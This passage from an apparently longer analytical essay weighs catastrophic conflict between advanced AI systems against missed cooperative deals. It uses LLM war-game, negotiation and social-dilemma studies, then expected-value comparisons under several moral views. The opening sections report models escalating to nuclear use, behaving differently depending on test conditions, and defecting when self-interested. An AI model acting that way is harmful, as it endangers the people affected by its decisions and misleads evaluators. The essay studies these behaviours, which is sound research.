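GPT-5.2 played very differently depending on whether the game had a deadline. It lost every open-ended game against the other models because it held back, but won 75% of its games with a deadline, where it escalated sharply when it was about to lose. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other in an open-ended game, it lasted 40 turns and neither went beyond nuclear signalling. A model that looks peaceful in one test may therefore escalate in another.

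These results are less informative about bargaining failures than they seem. A side gained territory in proportion to how much further it escalated than its opponent, and won by gaining enough. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so the models couldn't miss a deal that would have improved both scores, because none existed. The prompts also gave one side the role of aggressor, and in some it was told that the opportunity might not come again. The models' willingness to use nuclear weapons under these rules is worrying, but Payne's tournament didn't test how often they would fight if peace were worth more to them than victory.

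Earlier experiments had similar results. Payne cites a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. In another 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues found models significantly more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. These studies mostly used one-off decisions or simple payoffs, whereas Payne's games let models build a reputation over many turns. So the tendency to escalate isn't limited to one simulation, though it may still depend on prompts that describe a crisis.

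### How current models bargain and share

Models look far more cooperative in commercial negotiations. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, before counting losses from delay. The most capable models captured 98.9% of the surplus and the weakest 91.0%. The weakest also accepted contracts that lost one side money in 19.2% of negotiations, while the most capable never did.

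However, the models took an average of 2.98 rounds, against 1.25 for ideally rational bargainers. When the researchers counted delay as a loss, it used up between 21% and 34% of the surplus, depending on how patient the parties were. Nearly all the forgone gain in this setting came from deals the models reached later or on worse terms than they could have, so counting only failed negotiations would miss most of it.

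Cooperation is much less common when each agent can profit by taking advantage of the others. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told each of six models to maximise its own points in four games of this kind, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. On a scale where universal defection is 0% and full cooperation is 100%, the models averaged 7%. The newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned at length before answering. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game.

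The researchers then let models see how their partners had treated others, which raised the average to between 23% and 32%, depending on how much history they saw. The average was 59% when the same models played each other repeatedly, 70% when they could let a mediator act for them, and 80% when they could sign contracts with payments that depended on what each did. In a simulated population where higher-scoring models became more common, repeated play, mediation and contracts each brought the average to 99% or more, while it fell to 2% without such changes.

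The results fit the view that capable, self-interested agents most need a way to make commitments. They are less reassuring about free-riding in large groups, since even the public goods game had only three players. Tewolde and colleagues point out that universal defection also remains stable under all these rules, so contracts allow cooperation but don't guarantee it.

Studies of shared resources are more discouraging. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes an earlier test, GovSim, in which most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource. It also cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation, and capable models sometimes failed to coordinate even when they would have lost nothing by doing so. This is some evidence that missed cooperation won't disappear just because models get smarter.

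AI can also help people find gains that they miss. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, studied 344 people who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. After some pairs had agreed on a deal, a language model interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a new one, which replaced the original only if both accepted. Both accepted 87% of the time. The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms that one or both sides valued. Since each side had already secured a deal that the other couldn't change alone, they could more safely reveal information such as an urgent deadline. Earlier negotiation software had done much worse. In one study, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it.

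If this result carries over to more important negotiations, a trusted intermediary could recover a lot of forgone value with little effort. It might also help prevent wars, but only if both sides agree to confide in it before fighting starts. Unlike rivals on the brink of war, the pairs in the experiment had an agreement to fall back on.

### What these games can't show about later systems

Combining results from different games would not give a meaningful estimate of *m*/*q*, because Payne's models had nothing to trade and Liang and Xu's had no way to fight. The 95% and the 1.1% of negotiations that ended without a deal are both failure rates, but their ratio is not evidence about advanced AI. A more useful experiment would let the same agents trade, leave each other alone, attack or make threats, and would vary how much they could gain or lose. It would also let them inspect each other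 and make binding commitments, since much of the case for super-cooperation depends on those abilities.

Even that experiment would have serious limits. Current models usually pursue goals that a prompt gives them, and they lose nothing they care about in a simulated nuclear war. Future systems may have lasting goals of their own and know that their choices are real, which might make them more careful or more willing to take risks to protect what they want. Newer models have already replaced the ones in Payne's tournament, and small changes in training or instructions could alter the results. The experiments are better at revealing particular weaknesses, such as a refusal to concede or a habit of committing too soon. DiGiovanni's agenda proposes looking for such mistakes and lists Payne's simulation among the settings researchers might use.

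### The missing probabilities

No one seems to have published an estimate of the probability of catastrophic conflict between advanced AI systems, or of how it compares with the probability of missed cooperation. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni explain how conflict could happen without estimating how often it would. Kokotajlo gives no figure for commitment races either. DiGiovanni calls it "not overwhelmingly likely" that AI systems will adopt safe Pareto improvements, which could mean a 60% chance or a 95% chance.

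Published estimates of related risks are a poor guide to how likely catastrophic AI conflict is compared with missed cooperation. Goldstein cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. That includes accidents and takeovers by a single system, which could happen without conflict between AI systems. Critch gives at least a 10% chance of extinction through a gradual loss of control, which would involve a failure to cooperate but no fighting. The 1.2% estimate for an extinction-level war by 2100 comes from a curve fitted to human wars. None of these figures is paired with a comparable one for missed deals.

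If someone thinks that between 1% and 50% of important encounters will end in a missed deal, and between 0.01% and 1% in catastrophic conflict, the ratio of missed deals to conflicts, *m*/*q*, could be anything from 1 to 5,000. At a ratio of 1, conflict would account for more of the expected loss if it were even slightly worse than a typical missed deal, but at 5,000 it would have to be more than 5,000 times as bad.

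## The comparison worked out under different moral views

### The expected-value test

As before, the asymmetry claim holds if *qL* > *mG*, where *q* is the chance of catastrophic conflict, *L* is the resulting loss, *m* is the chance of a missed deal, and *G* is the forgone gain. Even without reliable estimates of *q* and *m*, we can work out what would have to be true for the claim to hold.

The earlier figures were 100 for full cooperation, 60 for no dealings, 20 for war and −200 for executed threats, so *G* is 40. If conflict occurs in 1% of encounters (*q*) and cooperation is missed in 50% (*m*), the average loss from missed cooperation is 0.5 × 40 = 20 per encounter. Each conflict would have to lose more than 2,000 to outweigh that. War can't lose that much, because there is only 60 to destroy. A conflict that creates disvalue could, but the executed threats in this example lose only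 260. Their outcome would have to be worse than −1,940 instead of −200.

The next table varies the assumptions. Total destruction costs 60 throughout, and executed threats cost 260.

| *q* | *m* | *G* | *L* must exceed | What costs enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 40 | 2,000 | Neither |
| 0.01% | 50% | 40 | 200,000 | Neither |
| 10% | 50% | 40 | 200 | Executed threats |
| 1% | 5% | 40 | 200 | Executed threats |
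| 1% | 1% | 40 | 40 | Both |
| 1% | 50% | 3 | 150 | Executed threats |
| 1% | 50% | 59,940 | 2,997,000 | Neither |

In the last row, cooperation multiplies the baseline by a thousand, as it might for a large group that funds a shared good. To pass the test, a conflict would then have to be about 50,000 times as bad as losing everything in the baseline. If the surplus is only 3, or 5% of the baseline, executed threats pass easily but total destruction still fails.

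A war also prevents any deal the agents might have made. If we count that lost deal as part of the war's harm, the loss from each war is *L* + *G*, and *L* has to exceed only 49 × 40 = 1,960. The choice of baseline, which reversed the conclusion in an earlier example, therefore matters little when missed deals are much more common than wars.

Whether a war stays within the dispute that caused it matters far more. Suppose there are 100 disputes like this one, each with a 1% chance of war. If a war destroys only the resource in dispute, the expected loss from war across all 100 is 100 × 0.01 × 60 = 60, while the expected loss from missed deals is 100 × 0.5 × 40 = 2,000. But suppose any war would spread and destroy all 100 resources. The chance of at least one war is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, so the expected loss from war is 0.63 × 6,000, or about 3,800. Destruction alone would then be enough to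 support the claim.

Even total destruction may lose less value than it seems, because someone else might use the remaining resources. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation. He also puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50%. If these successors would do as well as we would, preventing human extinction is worth perhaps 75% less than it appears. After a war between AI systems, though, surviving machines might take the resources before another species or aliens could.

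### Adding the badness ratio

The test so far treats the −200 as given. How bad an executed threat is depends on the badness ratio, *k*, which is how many units of good are needed to balance the bad that the same resources can produce. Suppose a share *f* of all resources goes into executed threats and the rest produces good things:

1. The good things are worth 1 − *f*, if using all resources well is worth 1.
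2. The executed threats are worth −*kf*.
3. The total is (1 − *f*) − *kf*, or 1 − (1 + *k*)*f*.
4. This reaches zero when *f* = 1/(1 + *k*).

The future becomes worth nothing when threats use up half of all resources if *k* is 1, but only 1% if *k* is 99. In a similar example from MacAskill, threats that take 1% of resources lower the value of the future by two percentage points if goods and bads weigh equally, but make it worse than nothing if bads weigh 100 times as much.

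Whether the future is good or bad overall does not determine whether more is lost from threats or from missed cooperation. Let *F* be the expected share of resources used for executed threats, counting both how likely they are and how much they use. *F* is 1% if threats are certain to take 1% of all resources, and also if there is a 1% chance that they take everything. Each unit of resources used for a threat would otherwise have produced one unit of good and now produces *k* units of bad, a loss of 1 + *k*. If cooperation would add a fraction *g* to the baseline and fails with probability *m*, the asymmetry claim holds when *F*(1 + *k*) > *mg*.

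The next table shows how large *k* must be if *m* is 50%. The 67% gain column matches the running example. Two parties with linear values can achieve at most a doubling.

| Expected share of resources in executed threats | Cooperation adds 5% | Cooperation adds 67% | Cooperation doubles value | Cooperation multiplies value by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 32 | 49 | About 50,000 |
| 0.1% | 24 | 332 | 499 | About 500,000 |
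| 0.01% | 249 | 3,332 | 4,999 | About 5 million |

Someone who thinks cooperation would add only a few per cent, and that threats could be expected to take 1% of resources, can accept the claim while giving bads only slightly more weight than goods. In the rest of the table, the claim requires a *k* in the tens, the hundreds or far higher.

In draft work, MacAskill estimates that suffering should count 4 to 10 times as much as happiness, allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is right. If the same resources could produce equal amounts of either, *k* would also be between 4 and 10. With *k* at 10 and a surplus of 67%, threats would have to take an expected 3% of all resources for the claim to hold. MacAskill expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. He suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than reducing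 s-risks, though he is far from certain.

### Whether resources make pain and pleasure equally well

Choosing a value for *k* requires judging both what resources can produce and how much that output matters. Two people with the same moral view may therefore choose different values because they disagree about engineering.

The best-known argument on the engineering side is in Carl Shulman's 2012 blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* It compares computing hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy with hardware designed to produce as much pain. Shulman's main assumption, quoted in Knutsson (2017), is that the two rates are equal "by symmetry". He also suggested why they seem unequal in people. An animal that dies loses all its future offspring, while a single mating gains it only a few, so evolution may have made the worst pains stronger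 than the best pleasures, an imbalance that a designed mind would not have to inherit.

Knutsson objects that it isn't clear what a unit of pleasure or pain would be. We could equally ask whether a machine can produce more units of fear or of pride from the same energy, and nobody would know how to answer. One common proposal in philosophy defines a unit as the smallest difference a subject can notice, but a machine built to have as many noticeable differences as possible might not seem to us to suffer very much. Knutsson also notes that the comparison ignores how hard it is to design the hardware, and it may be easier to design something that suffers than something that enjoys itself.

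Knutsson's objection weakens the argument for equal rates but doesn't support any particular alternative. If the units have no clear meaning, a *k* of 1,000 is as hard to defend on engineering grounds as a *k* of 1. Expecting equal rates is a reasonable starting point, but no measurement supports it.

Equal rates would still not make *k* equal to 1, because a threatener picks whatever harm the target hates most, while the people using the remaining resources may not be trying to produce as much good as possible. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that the best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others. If ordinary uses achieve a tenth of the possible good and threats achieve the maximum harm, *k* is 10 even for someone who weighs pain and pleasure equally. For someone who gives pain ten times the weight of pleasure, *k* would be 100.

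However, poor use of resources also leaves more for cooperation to improve. If ordinary uses achieve only a tenth of what is possible, ideal cooperation could multiply their value by ten, so *g* is 9. With *m* at 50% and *k* at 10, the asymmetry claim holds only if threats take an expected share of at least 41% of all resources. If cooperation would add only 67% because people would still use resources badly, 3% is enough. Assuming that resources are used poorly can therefore help or hurt the claim, depending on whether cooperation would fix the waste.

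### Views on which happiness can't make up for suffering

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give priority to reducing suffering. Lukas Gloor's *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* explains what such views imply for the long-run future. It calls a view downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, the view mainly recommends making bad things less likely. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally could therefore also be downside-focused, if suffering turned out to be much easier to prevent than happiness is to create.

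Gloor imagines a 10% chance that life on Earth goes on indefinitely as it is now, and another 10% chance that a civilisation spreads through space and fills it with suffering. Turning the Earth-bound future into a paradise would prevent all the suffering in it. But if the spacefaring future contains a million times as much suffering, making it even one percentage point less likely would prevent 100,000 times as much suffering in expectation (0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, compared with 0.1 × 1 = 0.1).

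Gloor also considers a flawed paradise in which 99% of lives are happy and 1% are constantly miserable. People who value large numbers of happy lives would rank it close to a perfect paradise. On a weakly downside-focused view, it would be about as good as the world today, and on a strongly downside-focused view, much worse. If each life uses the same resources, the flawed paradise is worth 0.98 at a badness ratio *k* of 1, 0 at 99, and −9 at 999.

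Some views set no limit on *k*. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, examines an argument that some suffering is so deep that no amount of wellbeing can compensate for it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. However large and happy a population is, adding it makes the world worse if enough lives that are not worth living come with it.
2. Some populations in deep suffering are worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
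3. So for any happy population, there is a number of slightly bad lives that outweighs it, and the population in deep suffering is worse still.
4. No happy population, however large, can therefore make up for that suffering.

The argument also needs some structural assumptions, such as transitivity (if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C). Someone who thinks that enough mild harms can be worse than any amount of agony will reject the second step. Simply adding up wellbeing leads to that view, though many people find it hard to accept that a vast number of slightly disappointing lives could be worse than a population in torment.

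The evolutionary explanation above also supports an objection to giving suffering so much weight. If evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, our intuitions come from a lopsided sample, and we might weigh the two equally if we knew the best pleasures possible. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* answers that equal intensity wouldn't show that pleasure can make up for suffering. It argues that suffering is a problem for whoever is in it, while nobody is harmed when a happy being never comes into existence. It adds that a strict moral symmetry would imply that torturing some beings is right if it gives enough pleasure to others. Defenders of symmetry usually reply that nobody should do this in practice, but the Center finds the implication implausible even in theory.

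The Center adds that evolution may have biased us in the opposite direction, because creatures with a powerful drive to go on existing have a motive to believe that life's pleasures are worth its pains. It also warns that future minds might still have evolution's imbalance, because competition could favour minds that suffer intensely if intense suffering is a good motivator.

A different objection concerns small probabilities. If no amount of happiness can outweigh one life of extreme suffering, then in an expected-value calculation a one-in-a-trillion chance of such a life outweighs a guarantee of a trillion blissful ones. Defenders can reply that the problem comes from multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous values, and that the view looks more reasonable when the suffering is certain. The reply has some force, but it doesn't help with the asymmetry claim, because that claim compares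 expected values. If *k* has no limit, even a tiny chance of executed threats outweighs any gain in happiness from cooperation, so the claim holds whatever *m* and *G* are.

That conclusion covers only gains in happiness. Cooperation can also reduce suffering, as in the earlier compromise between animal welfarists and deep ecologists, and when such a deal fails, the suffering continues. Suppose threats have a 1% chance of causing 1,000 units of suffering, and a deal that would prevent 50 units fails half the time. The expected losses are 10 units from threats and 25 from missed deals. Even people who care only about suffering would then reject the asymmetry claim.

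They would also disagree with most people about war, because a war that destroyed everything without causing much suffering would hardly count as a loss for them and might even prevent suffering later. Gloor finds most work on preventing human extinction unpromising on downside-focused views, except work on making AI safe. Gloor still argues that people with such views should not increase the risk of extinction, because they should allow for being wrong and cooperate with people who have other values.

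### When value has a ceiling

Many people reject linear values because of the gambles they seem to favour. For instance, on a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of a wonderful society confined to our solar system. On a bounded view, that society could already have most of the maximum possible value.

MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish two ways to combine goods and bads when value has a ceiling. Joint views subtract the bads from the goods and then apply the ceiling to the difference. Separate views apply one curve to the goods and another to the bads, then subtract the value of the bads from the value of the goods. Suppose *x* units of good are worth *x*/(*x* + 1), so that one unit gets halfway to a ceiling of 1. If a future contains 10 units of good and 1 of bad, its value is 9/10 = 0.90 on a joint view. On a separate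 view that uses the same curve for bads, its value is 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41.

The difference hardly matters in a small world but can be decisive in a large one. Suppose there are 600 units of good with no dealings and 1,000 with full cooperation. With a ceiling, these are worth 600/601 = 0.9983 and 1,000/1,001 = 0.9990, so missing the deal loses only about 0.0007. Total destruction loses 0.9983, about 1,500 times as much. The next table compares other conflicts in the same way. In the last column, 1% of the baseline resources produce bads instead of goods, and *k* is only 1.

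| View | Loss if war destroys half, as a multiple of *G* | Loss if war destroys everything | Loss if 1% goes into executed threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| Bounded, summed jointly | 2.5 | 1,500 | 0.05 |
| Bounded, summed separately, with an equal limit on bads | 2.5 | 1,500 | 1,300 |
| Goods bounded, bads unlimited, summed separately | 2.5 | 1,500 | 9,000 |

The asymmetry claim holds wherever the figure is greater than *m*/*q*, which was 50 in the original example. All three bounded views therefore support the claim for wars that destroy everything, even if those wars create no disvalue. None supports it for a war that destroys half of everything, because the survivors still have 300 units and are almost at the ceiling. On the separate views, threats that take only 1% of resources are also enough to support the claim, because the first few units of bad count for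 a great deal however much good there is.

This gives the asymmetry claim a basis that doesn't require *k* to be large. But the result depends on the size of the future in the example. With 0.6 units of good in the baseline and 1 unit with full cooperation, the same formula gives values of 0.375 and 0.5, so total destruction is only three times as bad as a missed deal. The claim therefore holds only if the future is already close to the ceiling without cooperation.

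The weight these results deserve depends on whether such ceilings are plausible. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations, our descendants can change the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a short stretch, so such a view behaves like a linear one. The results in the table require a ceiling on the difference that our own civilisation makes. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that, under such views, one option can rank above another that gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a better chance of reaching some levels.

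Another problem with joint views is that a tiny change can greatly alter the total value. Suppose a million galaxies are full of misery, and happiness in other galaxies exactly balances it. Adding one flourishing society around a single star would raise the total from zero to half the ceiling. A similar swing occurs in the table if *k* is 100. Threats that take 1% of resources then produce 600 units of bad against 594 of good. If bads have the same curve below zero, the loss rises from 0.05 to about 2,800 times *G*.

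A limit on how bad things can get is also hard to defend, because it implies that adding vastly more suffering to a world near the limit would barely matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the least implausible bounded views are perhaps those that add up goods and bads separately and set no limit on the bads. In the table, executed threats come out worst under these views. So if value has a low upper limit, the case for taking threats seriously is probably strong.

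But the table starts from a future with nothing bad in it until someone carries out a threat. If people also create bads through indifference, as they do now in factory farms, a deal to stop this could matter more than preventing threats. Suppose the baseline already contains 6 units of bad, threats would add another 6, and the view sets the same limit on bads as on goods. The first 6 units reduce the future's value by 6/7, or 0.86, and all 12 reduce it by 12/13, or 0.92. Missing a deal that would remove the first 6 loses 13 times as much value as the threats do. If there is no limit on bads, the two losses are equal.

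In its essay on compromise, Forethought considers whether the future would be "mostly great" on different moral views if executed threats took up a small but meaningful share of resources. "Mostly great" means at least half as good as the best future humanity could realistically achieve. This seems likely only if value has a ceiling, goods and bads are summed jointly, and bads don't weigh very heavily. If goods and bads are summed separately, the future would be worth nothing at best when bads have a limit comparable to that of goods, and would probably be worse than nothing when bads have no limit. On linear views, where value has no ceiling, a mostly great future is uncertain even if bads weigh no more than goods, because groups with linear values may find few deals that suit them all. Preventing threats would solve the problem on views with a ceiling but not on linear views, where most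 of the shortfall comes from compromise that never happens or isn't possible.

### Counting only people alive now

If only people who already exist matter, most of the thousandfold surplus would not count, because people alive today can make little use of distant galaxies. Most astronomical suffering would not count either, because it would happen to minds that don't exist yet.

Suppose the average person has 40 good years left. In a war that kills everyone, each person loses 40 years. If cooperation would make those years 5% better, missing it is equivalent to losing 2 years, so the war is 20 times as bad. If cooperation would make them 20% better, the war is 5 times as bad. At the original odds, missed deals are 50 times as common as such wars, so the forgone gains are larger in both cases. The losses from war would be larger if missed deals were only a few times as common.

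If cooperation on medicine would instead give each person another 200 good years, missing it would be five times as bad as the war. A gain that large is plausible if advanced AI systems do the research, though they might also develop the medicine without any agreement. Preventing near-term deaths usually seems more urgent to people who focus on the present, and MacAskill notes that special obligations to people alive now generally favour work on survival. But the expected-value test supports that priority only if the missed deals would have brought modest gains.

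On a related view, creating a miserable being is bad but creating a happy one is not good. Gloor lists such views among those that may turn out downside-focused. On these views, all the suffering that executed threats would create counts, as does harm to existing people, but almost none of the gain from filling galaxies with happy lives does. The asymmetry claim is much stronger on these views than on the view that only people alive now matter, although both exclude most of the happiness cooperation could bring.

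### The verdicts, and how to average them

The following table collects the results.

| View | When the asymmetry claim holds |
|---|---|
| Linear values, with *k* near 1 | When cooperation would add only a few per cent, or when any war would spread to nearly everything |
| Linear values, with *k* in the hundreds | When threats can be expected to take around 0.1% to 1% of resources and cooperation would at most double value |
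| Bounded values, summed jointly | When conflict destroys nearly everything or tips the balance from good to bad |
| Bounded values, summed separately | When even small threats are likely enough, unless cooperation would remove as many bads as threats would add |
| No amount of happiness outweighs severe suffering | When conflict can be expected to cause more severe suffering than missed deals would have prevented |
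| Only people alive now count | When the missed gains are modest and deadly wars are not much rarer than missed deals |

It is hard for people who aren't sure which view is right to average the views by how plausible each seems, because the views have no common unit. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with two options. The cautious option has a 5% chance of the best feasible future, a 90% chance of a pleasant but much smaller utopia, and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction, and a 10% chance of the worst future.

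The comparison uses three moral views, treated as equally likely: a linear view, a view that limits both goods and bads, and a view that limits only goods. On the first two, the worst future is as bad as the best is good. On the third, the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. If we set extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 on every view, the cautious option averages about 0.5 and the ambitious one about −330. The third view determines this result because it accounts for nearly all of the −330.

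We could instead assume that the worst future is equally bad on the linear view and the view with unlimited bads. The best future is then 10,000 times as valuable on the linear view as on the other two. The cautious option now averages about 170 and the ambitious one about 1,670. Only the exchange rate between the moral views has changed, not the views themselves, their plausibility or the options. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the more plausible methods give linear views more influence over choices among good futures, but they don't draw strong conclusions. Averaging over moral views therefore can't yet show whether we should worry more about executed threats or missed cooperation.

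### What to work on next

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks it makes sense to focus on Clifton's research agenda if s-risks far outweigh every other risk, because conflict and executed threats are the most plausible way for suffering on that scale to arise. An AI system that is indifferent to people has little reason to make them suffer when it could do without them. If s-risks are worse than extinction but not far worse, Shah expects other technical safety research to do more good, because an indifferent AI system taking control seems both more likely than catastrophic conflict and easier to prevent through technical work.

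In the discussion that followed, one commenter objected that suffering needn't come from conflict. The commenter argued that if an intergalactic civilisation used even 0.01% of its resources for realistic simulations that contained suffering, the total would vastly exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. Shah replied that the earlier comment was about the largest s-risks, where something deliberately produces suffering on a wide scale. Shah also agreed that the agenda could matter for strategy research, and that parts of it apply to dealings between people and AI systems.

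Shah's judgement depends on how bad the problem is, how likely it is and how much research can do about it. The asymmetry claim covers only the first two. MacAskill makes a similar distinction when comparing survival with the quality of the future. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 10% of what is possible, eliminating the risk to survival gains 2 percentage points of the best possible value. Making every surviving future ideal gains 72 points, 36 times as much. MacAskill still considers the two roughly equal priorities, mainly because it is unclear how much anyone can do to improve the quality of the future. Work on the larger problem would achieve less per hour if each hour solved less than a thirty-sixth as large a share of it as an hour spent on the smaller problem would solve of that one.

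The number of people already working on a problem matters too, because they have probably taken the easiest opportunities. Suppose conflict causes an expected loss of 30 and has 300 researchers working on it, while missed cooperation causes an expected loss of 10 and has 50. Each doubling of either group prevents another tenth of that problem's original loss. An additional researcher therefore prevents loss roughly in proportion to the original loss divided by the size of the group. That gives 30/300 = 0.1 for conflict and 10/50 = 0.2 for missed cooperation, so the next researcher does twice as much good on missed cooperation. If the group sizes were swapped, the next researcher would do 18 times as much good on conflict.

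*Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross Cause Fund* argues that, in charitable funding generally, the value of giving more to an area changes as money flows into it. The fund's founders also doubt that anyone can be confident enough to put everything into a single cause.

*AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* suggests that research on bargaining failures may be urgent, because many of them result from hasty commitments that could be made before the people in charge have thought much about the problem. An early division of the galaxies could be just as final, so which problem is more urgent depends partly on which decision comes first.

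MacAskill notes that a world that needs saving from extinction is more likely than average to be badly coordinated, so its future is probably worth less than average even if it is saved. In the running example, preventing total destruction saves 60 in a typical world. But if agents that come close to destroying each other would achieve only 30 without a war, because they also arm heavily and refuse to trade, preventing their war saves half as much. Helping such agents trust each other could do more, because it would make war less likely and also increase what they achieve in peace.
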